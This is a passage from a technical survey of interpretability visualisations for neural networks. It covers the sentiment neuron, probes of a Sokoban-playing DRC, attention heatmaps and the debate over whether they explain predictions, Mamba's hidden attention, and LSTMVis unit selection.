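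Radford and colleagues then used the model's final cell state as a summary of a review, and trained a simple classifier on it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. This worked with very few labelled examples, so they suspected that only a few of the 4,096 values mattered. They inspected the classifier's weights and found one unit whose weight stood out from the rest.

Radford and colleagues found this unit by calculation before they drew it. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this one number classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. From this small difference, they concluded that the unit contained almost all the information about sentiment that the model had kept.

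The heatmaps colour the text of reviews from red for negative to green for positive, and the colour changes with the reviewer's mood. The six reviews were chosen at random, but from a set of 100 described as high-contrast, so they show what the unit can do better than what it usually does. At an accuracy of 92.30 per cent, the final value is on the wrong side of the threshold for about one review in thirteen, and the heatmaps don't show what those reviews look like.

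They also held the unit at 1 or at −1 while the model wrote reviews. With the unit at 1 the model wrote praise, and with the unit at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, with some positive sentences, possibly because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They present samples rather than a count, but the effect is clear enough to show that the unit influences what the model writes, which a heatmap could not have shown.

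The claim about almost all the information did not hold up so well. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the trained model and fitted new classifiers on four sets of reviews: with all the units, with every unit except the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
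|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short film reviews) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the famous unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. Using the unit alone lowered accuracy by about three points on the three sets of short reviews, which on the Stanford set means nearly 40 per cent more errors. Radford and colleagues had made their comparison on IMDB, where the unit performs best.

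The two results are compatible because a single unit can be nearly sufficient for a task without being necessary, if other units carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times on the Stanford reviews. In more than half of the trials, the random units did better than the sentiment neuron, so other units also carry information about sentiment. The sentiment neuron is still remarkable, since it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match it.

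However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's input, after the model had read the review with the unit in place. The sentiment neuron could still influence the other units at every character, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. The experiment shows that the information is also available in other units, but not how the model would read or write without the sentiment neuron. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that holding the neuron at a fixed value changes the text.

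Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how well the final state summarises a review. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16 per cent. One word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of a positive word lowered accuracy on them to 50.30 per cent. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review was hardly affected.

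This fits the earlier heatmaps. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which changes as the text does. The heatmaps accurately showed its activity from character to character, but it would be a mistake to read the unit's last value as the sentiment of the whole review.

Radford and colleagues looked for a single unit, but later work on transformers has looked for directions in the state. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment in each of a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes the model's output.

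### A hidden state drawn over a game board

Two recent studies of the puzzle game Sokoban went further in using interventions to check pictures. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious.

Both studies examine a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns from rewards alone, without being given a model of how each move changes the board. Its behaviour nevertheless looks like planning. For instance, it solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move.

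The DRC's state has the shape of the board, whereas an ordinary LSTM's state is a list in no meaningful order. The DRC has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. The network updates every square with the same small filter, which covers that square and its eight neighbours. A researcher can therefore lay a heatmap of a channel over the board, square for square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and drawing a heatmap after each one gives three successive heatmaps per move.

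In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the state contains a plan. On their board of 8 by 8 squares, the three layers hold 6,144 cell values in total. They trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the player will next step onto it and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". A probe receives only the 32 values at the square it is making a prediction about.

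The probes did far better than similar probes given the board but not the state. Adding the neighbouring squares' values improved the probes only slightly, so the information about a square seems to be stored at that square, which justifies drawing it there.

Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short route appears and meets an obstacle, and a longer route replaces it. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the arrows became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

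These pictures show semantic progression because the probes translate the values into intended moves, which the arrows show. As with any probe, though, the network might not use this information.

To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector that a probe uses to recognise "never" to the cell state at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads into it. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box. Each set consisted of 25 hand-made levels in eight orientations. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

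| Layer altered | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly redirect the network, and the arrows after an intervention show the new route. Interventions with random probes also sent the player the long way round in about three levels out of ten, though the rate varied greatly from one probe to the next. The 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it would look without this comparison.

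In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of another DRC directly, without probes, and tried to label each one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had earlier examined the same network with probes. Twenty channels each show where boxes will move in one direction, and ten do the same for the player. Another 29 combine several directions. Eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, and eight represent the next move. They could not interpret the remaining 21.

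In total, 75 of the 96 channels were readable, or 78 per cent, compared with Karpathy's 5 per cent of cells. The task probably explains much of this gap, because a Sokoban board has few things worth representing and a channel laid out on the board is easier to interpret than a line of coloured text. The labels also vary in strictness. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the channels' activations from features of the board and future moves, the correlation was 66.4 per cent for the box channels, 48.0 per cent for the combined ones and 40.2 per cent for the unlabelled ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the features were simple yes-or-no ones, but the difference between a combined channel and an unreadable one still seems small.

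The channels in these heatmaps do not line up exactly with the board. A path may appear a square or two away from where it belongs, and a reader could easily conclude that the network plans to push boxes through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's offset and shifted all their heatmaps to correct for it.

The heatmaps show some things that the arrows do not. For example, two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. Some channels represent the later push well in advance, while channels for the near future represent it only after the first box has passed. Someone who looked only at a short-term channel would think that the network had not yet taken the second box into account.

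Taufeeque and colleagues then tested the labels. They used the term "path channels" for the 59 channels that represent box moves, player moves and combined directions. They erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute the channels from current information. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. To account for the difference in group size, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent.

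In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels according to their labels to make the network choose a different move. Over 10,000 moves, editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and editing the player channels 53.2 per cent. They say the second figure is lower because the player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. The corresponding scores for probes were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. They think some of the probes' weight was on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

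The most effective edits, at 99.7 per cent, were to four channels that spread the next move across the whole board. These four are also among the 37 channels whose erasure did little damage. The network works out the next move afresh each time, so it loses little if it forgets the previous one. A bright square in a heatmap does not show how much a channel remembers, which the erasure measured, or how much it controls, which the edits measured.

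Pictures of activity over time also suggested how the plan develops, and altering the network confirmed some of this. In a level with two equally good routes, both lit up at first, and within a couple of moves the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed lit. In a larger level, one route ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back along the route, and the network found another. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept planning through the wall.

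The forget gates had surprisingly little effect on this LSTM's performance. Replacing each one by its average value reduced the share of levels solved by only 2.66 per cent, whereas doing the same to the input gate, the output gate or the candidate values left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the information from earlier steps travels through the hidden state and the filters that read it, and only a little through the cell state. A saturation plot of this network's forget gates would therefore mostly describe a component that contributes little to its performance.

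### What the choice of cells hides

These heatmaps record activity progression well. Their colours show the network's own values, apart from the squashing and any correction of position, so readers can see when a value changed and by how much. The heatmap of a selected cell is as accurate as that of any other cell, and it misleads only if readers assume the cell is typical.

Feature semantics is different, because a label such as "quotation cell" is a claim about passages and cells that are not in the picture. Strobelt and colleagues carefully credit Karpathy's pictures with showing that "selected cells" can model clear events. Researchers usually choose both the cell and the text to colour, so readers can't see how many other cells were unreadable or did the same job, or what mistakes the chosen cell makes on other text. Those mistakes would often be the best guide to what the cell really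 responds to. For example, a cell that stays on after a quotation ends may be tracking speech in general, or the distance from the last quotation mark.

Both problems are easy to fix without a new kind of picture. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to label every channel and reported how many they could not label. For the text, a researcher can decide on the label first and then colour passages drawn at random from the whole test set, including some in which the cell should stay off. Radford and colleagues came close to this by choosing six reviews at random, but they drew them from the hundred with the most contrast instead of from all the reviews.

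## Attention heatmaps

An attention heatmap shows how heavily a network weights each input word when it produces an output. A simple attention layer computes a single weight for each pair of input word and output step, so you can show all the weights in one heatmap without first choosing a cell to plot.

Attention began as a fix for translation networks with two recurrent parts, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation word by word. The encoder passed the decoder only one vector, however long the sentence was. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was why such networks translated long sentences badly. They kept the encoder's hidden state at every word and gave the decoder a new mixture of these states before it wrote each word.

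### From scores to a weighted sum

Write h_j for the encoder's state at source word j, and s_{i-1} for the decoder's state just before it writes word i. For a source sentence of n words, the mixture takes three steps:

```
e_ij = v · tanh(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j)            score
w_ij = exp(e_ij) / (exp(e_i1) + ... + exp(e_in))  weight
z_i  = w_i1 h_1 + ... + w_in h_n                  context vector
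```

The first line is a small neural network that scores how well a source position fits the next output word. Its weights v, W_a and U_a are trained with the rest of the system. The second line is the softmax function, which makes every attention weight positive and the attention weights for each output word add up to 1. The decoder then uses the context vector z_i to generate word i.

Suppose a network is translating "the red car" as "la voiture rouge" and is about to write "voiture". With invented states of two units and invented scores, the calculation goes as follows:

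| Source word | Encoder state | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| red | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| car | (2, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |

The context vector is 0.11 times the first state plus 0.04 times the second plus 0.84 times the third, or about (1.80, 0.93), which is close to the state at "car". In the heatmap, this step is a row of three squares, two dark and one bright. The squares show only the weights, not the encoder states in the second column of the table. A network with completely different states at these three words would produce an identical row if its scores were the same.

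### The alignment heatmap

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their network to translate English into French and drew its attention weights as a grid, with a column for each English word and a row for each French word. Black means a weight of 0 and white a weight of 1. The grid shows activity progression, with the decoder's time steps running down the page.

Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, since English and French word order mostly agree. The pattern changes where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The row for "zone" is bright at "Area", two words past the diagonal, and the next two rows are bright at "Economic" and then "European". Bahdanau and colleagues chose three of their four example sentences at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words, so the pattern is probably typical for sentences of that length. They judged the alignments only by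 whether they looked right, but attention clearly improved the translations. Their network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a network without attention trained on the same sentences.

Another of their examples is "the man", translated as "l'homme". The row for "l'" is bright at both "the" and "man", and they explain that the network needs the noun to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". That is plausible, but the weights can't establish it. The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, and the state at each word joins their two hidden states. The backward network reads "man" before "the", so the state in the column labelled "the" may already contain everything needed to choose "l'", and the network might have chosen it with no weight on "man".

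A column label in an attention heatmap shows which word the encoder was processing when it produced a state, but readers can easily mistake the label for a description of what the state contains. This mistake does little harm in translation, because states mostly reflect nearby words and readers can check the alignment against a dictionary. It matters more when people use the attention weights to explain a decision.

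### Whether the weights explain a prediction

Researchers soon added attention to classifiers. For example, an LSTM processes a film review in both directions, attention combines its states into one context vector, and a final layer turns that vector into the probability that the review is positive. The heatmap then has only one row, usually drawn as shading over the text, and seems to show why the network made its prediction.

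*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a negative review that the network gives a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention falls mainly on "waste", in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then constructed different attention weights, which fall mainly on "was". When they applied these weights to the same states in the same network, the probability was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

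The final layer reduces the context vector to one number, the weighted average of the numbers that the separate states would give. Suppose three states would give −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8, because each reflects the tone of the whole review. Any set of attention weights then gives a number between −4.8 and −4.4, and a probability between 0.008 and 0.012, so the verdict is the same for every possible heatmap.

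To find out how common such cases are, Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs on text classification (film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge notes), on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the predictions.

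They used two other measures, leave-one-out and the gradient. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures how much the prediction changes. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as a word's vector changes.

Heatmaps can also show gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) coloured each coordinate of each word's vector by its saliency, the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that coordinate. This derivative is calculated back through all the hidden states, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the input word itself, whereas attention only weights the hidden state at that word. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in a simple recurrent network and in two kinds of LSTM. But a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. For "I hate the movie though the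 plot is interesting", the simple network's heatmap highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have made the result negative despite its low saliency.

Jain and Wallace compared the rankings of words with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. On long film reviews from IMDb it was 0.37, so the two measures put roughly two-thirds of all pairs of words in the same order, compared with half by chance. Leave-one-out agreed with attention slightly less, at about 0.30. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They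 suspect that the recurrent states cause the low agreement, since each state may reflect every word in the text while the heatmap assigns its weight to one.

Neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives a definitive measure of importance, as Li and colleagues' example shows and Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They also concede that the arbitrary ordering of many unimportant words could lower τ. But this noise should have lowered τ in all the comparisons, and gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention on nearly every dataset.

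To test the second expectation, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times while leaving the states unchanged. Many predictions hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, it came close to 0.69. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classed as showing diabetes. A few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis, and taking the weight off them changed the prediction.

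So for these classifiers, a heatmap alone does not show that the network classified a review as negative because of the word "waste". The result does not directly apply to alignment heatmaps, because Jain and Wallace left out translation, where explanation is less often the aim.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but object to their search for alternative weights. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and it learns to do this jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, without computing them from the states, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust many weights while preserving only one number, and it would be surprising if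 it failed.

They proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM on the two-class datasets. First, they trained the network with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets its score fell by less than 0.01, which showed that attention contributed almost nothing, so they dropped these datasets as uninformative for the dispute. Second, they trained eight copies from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this change alone. The copies agreed well on short film-review sentences but differed widely on notes from patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less surprising.

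For the third test they built a simpler classifier that handles each word separately, without recurrence, and imposed the LSTM's attention weights on it. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. For the fourth test they trained a fairer adversary, a single network trained on the whole dataset to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The last three columns are for the word-by-word classifier with different weights imposed on it.

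| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Equal weights | LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simpler classifier on every dataset, and more than weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse than the LSTM's on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to a few telling words in that dataset, which make good weights hard to replace and so kept the adversary's weights closer to the LSTM's.

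However, on all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an adversarial network whose attention diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average and whose F1 score stayed within 0.01 of the original's. Greater divergence usually lowered the F1 score, and did so sooner than the text-by-text search had suggested, but it had almost no effect on the score for the short sentences.

In the IMDb row, the adversarial LSTM that supplied the weights scored 0.905, as good as the original, while the word-by-word classifier that used them scored only 0.700. The weights fell on uninformative words, but the LSTM still scored well because its states at those words carried information from the rest of the review. The third test therefore shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but not that an LSTM's prediction depends on the words it weights. The adversarial LSTM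 is good evidence that it doesn't have to.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which give a sensible reason for the prediction, from faithful ones, which give the network's actual reason. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but say that their own adversaries should worry anyone who wants faithful ones. On this point, the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Later researchers tried to make the weights more trustworthy, for instance by forcing most of them to zero. Bastings and Filippova instead asked, as *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions, why anyone worries about attention when saliency measures already exist.

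### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba, the state-space model introduced earlier, has no attention layer. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that its recurrence can nevertheless be rewritten as a grid of weights. The derivation is short if the state is a single number. Let α_t be the share of the old state that survives step t, k_t the factor on the new input, and q_t the factor with which the layer reads the state out:

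```
h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + k_t x_t        y_t = q_t h_t
```

Starting from zero and substituting each state into the next gives

```
h_1 = k_1 x_1
h_2 = α_2 k_1 x_1 + k_2 x_2
h_3 = α_3 α_2 k_1 x_1 + α_3 k_2 x_2 + k_3 x_3
```

The output y_3 is q_3 times the last line, so it is a weighted sum of the three inputs, just as a context vector is a weighted sum of states. The weight of input j in output t is q_t k_j multiplied by every α from step j+1 to step t. With all the q's and k's at 1, α_2 = 0.9 and α_3 = 0.1, the grid is:

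| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |

The low α at the third step dims both earlier inputs, and they stay dim in every later row unless a large q magnifies them, which also magnifies everything else in that state. Ordinary attention, by contrast, can give any single word a high weight at any time. A real Mamba channel has several state coordinates, each with its own grid, and adds the grids together, so an input that fades in one coordinate can persist in another.

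This works because Mamba's update, unlike an LSTM's, is linear in the old state. But the factors depend on the inputs, so changing x_2 would also change α_2, k_2 and q_2. The 0.1 in the last row is therefore x_2's share of this particular output, not the effect of removing x_2.

The grids also lack a softmax. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) describes this as the main difference from standard attention, whose weights add up to 1, whereas Mamba's fade with distance. Mamba's weights can also be negative. Ali and colleagues drew absolute values, which hides whether an input pushed the output up or down, and stretched each grid to fill the colour scale, which makes some nearly inactive columns look active. Each channel also has its own grid. A Mamba language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, or about 49,000 grids for a single text,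 so in practice people look at averages.

Ali and colleagues tested averaged maps on image classifiers by blacking out pixels in order of weight. When they blacked out the heaviest pixels first, Mamba's average accuracy over the whole process was 17.3 per cent, against 20.7 per cent for a comparable transformer with its own attention map. Lower is better in this test, because it means the map gave the most weight to pixels that mattered. When they blacked out the lightest pixels first, a good map should have preserved accuracy, and Mamba did worse, at 34.0 against 40.8 per cent. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, in which case neither comparison is strong evidence about the quality of the maps.

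### Corrections to the hidden maps

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba layer. A convolution first mixes each word with the few words before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result before it enters the recurrence. A gate then scales the recurrence's output. Because of the convolution, column j of a hidden-attention map doesn't represent word j alone. The same is true of a column in an alignment heatmap.

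*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) follows each word's contribution through all of these parts and colours the square by the size of the resulting vector. The split into contributions is approximate because it treats the SiLU of a sum as the sum of the SiLUs. To test how much this matters, Pitorro and Treviso continued training one model with SiLU removed, which makes the split exact. Its translations were about as good and its maps hardly changed.

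One test compared the uncorrected and corrected maps on a task with a known answer. Small Mamba models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original, and the map should show a diagonal line. On a score where 1 is a perfect match with that pattern, the uncorrected maps of Mamba-2 scored 0.49 and the corrected ones 0.86. The gain was much smaller for the first version of Mamba, from 0.36 to 0.41, or to 0.47 with another way of measuring contributions.

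Pitorro and Treviso also returned to word alignment in translation. On German–English sentences aligned by people, the error rate for the smaller first-version model fell from 0.84 to 0.46. Each figure is for the layer that did best, and an error rate of 0.46 is still high. The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a network might translate a word correctly without relying on the source words a human aligner would match to it.

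A token's position also affects its weight. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that hidden attention in the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrates on the first token, increasingly with each layer, until it outweighs nearly everything else in the last layers. Transformers show the same pattern, known as an attention sink. Mamba has no softmax, so the pattern can't be due to one common explanation for transformers, that softmax weights must add up to 1 and the surplus has to go somewhere. Fading doesn't explain it either, since the first token has passed through the most α's. The bright first column appears regardless of what the first word is, so it isn't evidence of that word's importance.

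In video, the favoured position is the one the network read last. VideoMamba scans the frames in both directions, and its classifier uses the state at the end of the backward scan, just after the network has read the first frame. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) examined 300 clips of 16 frames from Kinetics-400, a collection of human actions. MambaLRP, which traces the prediction backwards through the layers, ranked the first frame highest in 67 per cent of the clips, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

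The method of Trędowicz and colleagues unrolls the recurrence as above, but only for the state that the classifier reads. It divides that state exactly among the patches of the video, then uses an approximation to relate the state to the final prediction. To score whole frames, they divide by a measure of how much each position could contribute to the classifier's input regardless of what the frame showed, which partly removes the advantage of being read last. On instructional videos with marked steps, the highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step in 53 to 59 per cent of clips, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for random scores. MambaLRP was still better at picking out regions within frames. On Kinetics-400, the first frame still scored highest in 28 per cent of clips. Some of that preference may be real, because the fading that favours the last frame read also affects the network's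 own prediction.

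## Line graphs of selected units

Line graphs show the values that attention heatmaps leave out, but someone has to choose which units to draw. In LSTMVis, the user marks a phrase and the tool selects the units that are active throughout it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) instead removed each unit in turn and drew those whose removal reduced the network's accuracy most.

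### Selecting units by their activity

An early prototype of LSTMVis made users set a separate range of values for each word. This was cumbersome for longer phrases and drew attention away from the text. In the finished tool, the user drags across a phrase and sets a single threshold. A unit is on at a word if its activation is at least the threshold, and off otherwise. LSTMVis selects the units that are on at every word of the phrase. The user can also require them to be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both.

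Suppose a network has four units with the invented activations below, and the user marks "a small boat" with a threshold of 0.3.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saw | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| small | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| boat | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| and | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Units 1, 2 and 4 are on throughout the phrase, but unit 3 is off at "small" and is removed. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would also remove unit 1. At 0.3, requiring the units to be off at "saw" removes unit 2, and requiring them to be off at "and" removes unit 4. That leaves only unit 1, which is on for exactly this phrase.

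LSTMVis then searches the dataset for other stretches of text, of any length, with similar activity. For each candidate, it finds the units that are on throughout and counts how many of them belong to the selection. Candidates with more shared units rank higher. If two are equal, the one with fewer extra units ranks higher, and length settles any remaining ties. For the selection of units 1, 2 and 4, three candidates might rank as follows:

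| Candidate | Units on throughout | Shared units | Extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tall ship | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 0 |
| her old coat | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran home | 1, 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the user required the selected units to be off before or after the phrase, the candidates must meet the same condition. The tool displays the best 50 matches, one per row. It can colour each word by the number of shared units or by an annotation such as its part of speech.

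The ranking compares only patterns of on and off, not the words or annotations, so anything else the matches have in common is informative. If nearly all of them are noun phrases, the user can hypothesise that the selected units represent noun phrases.

### Brackets, noun phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on artificial strings of brackets and digits. The brackets were nested up to four deep, and each digit equalled the depth at its position. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on these strings. The lines moved mainly at the brackets. When the researchers marked an opening bracket followed by a 4, several units were on, and the matches were stretches of various lengths at the fourth level. The selected units were also on inside an empty pair of brackets, which suggests that they followed the depth itself, although a unit that only recognised the digit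 4 could have produced many of the other matches.

A harder case was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that predicted the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Strobelt and colleagues marked "a very marked improvement" and required the units to turn off at the last word. All the matches were noun phrases, and they began with different words, so the units were not simply responding to "a". A selection that began with "has invited" returned various unfinished verb phrases.

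To check this outside the tool, they then worked out which units the selection rule would pick for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, and projected these sets onto two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase mostly fell in different areas. This is better evidence than the list of matches because it includes phrases that the search might never have returned.

Single units in the text models rarely had a recognisable meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. Units were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some of them switched on at the start of a common chord progression and switched off when it resolved.

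### What users did with the tool

Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016 and changed it in response to comments. For example, several users misunderstood a display that marked active units in two ways, so the designers removed the duplication. A researcher who used the tool on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA asked for zooming and more annotation tracks. He also noticed, without needing to know what any unit stood for, that one layer was using very few of its units and that another contained errors from a badly aligned component.

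The project's website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days. Only about a tenth of visitors tried the demonstration, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. These figures show interest in the tool, but Strobelt and colleagues did not test whether its users reached correct conclusions about their networks.

### Why a match does not confirm a meaning

*Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* used LSTMVis to examine a network trained on records of loan applications. One cell was active when the company refused a loan and the case then ended. The matches were the same two events, sometimes with another event between them. The study concluded that the cell seemed to represent the end of refused applications.

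But the cell might be active at the end of every case. If the records contain many refused applications, they could fill all 50 places in the list, and the user would never see the approved or cancelled ones. To tell the two readings apart, the researchers would have to check whether the cell is off at other endings. The search can't do this, because it returns only places where the selected cells are on.

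Newspaper text is full of noun phrases, so even an arbitrary list of passages would contain some. The list also leaves out the noun phrases that fail to activate the units, which could be the majority.

Matches also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, a transformer. In one dataset, the neuron appeared to encode something about song titles. In a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, so a researcher who used only the first dataset would have found a convincing pattern but mislabelled the neuron.

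Even a unit that follows noun phrases perfectly in every dataset may have little influence on the output. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, then removed them. Accuracy dropped by 20.91 per cent in Gemma, 12.72 per cent in Mistral, and less in the other five models. It did not drop most for the phenomena with the most consistent units.

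### Too many lines

Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that networks with more than 500 units are hard to analyse as a whole with their line graphs. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* argues that the design doesn't scale to hundreds or thousands of units, and introduces RNNVis partly for this reason. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection in *DeepSeer*, and group similar hidden states instead of drawing individual units. Their experiment with 28 programmers compared DeepSeer with a method that doesn't use the network's internals, so it doesn't show how well people can use line graphs.

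The selection rule partly answers the objection, since users need to read only the lines it keeps. However, it works only for people who already have a phrase in mind, so it is much less useful for finding something nobody has thought to look for.

A more basic difficulty would remain even with two lines, because the rule tests each unit separately and can miss information that several units hold jointly. In the two-unit bracket counter, the depth is 2 at the second opening bracket and at "b". Suppose a user marks these two characters and requires the units to be off on either side. Unit 1 is 2 at both the bracket and the "a" before it, so no threshold can include the bracket and exclude the "a". Unit 2 is 1 at both "b" and the closing bracket that follows, so no threshold can include "b" and exclude the closing bracket. The rule therefore selects neither unit at any threshold, even though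 their average is exactly the depth. In the alternative network, which keeps the depth in its own unit, the rule selects that unit with a threshold of 2.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though "car" is closer. To predict the verb correctly, a network has to store whether the first noun is singular or plural while it processes the second. Lakretz and colleagues studied how an existing LSTM does this. The network had two layers of 650 units and had been trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

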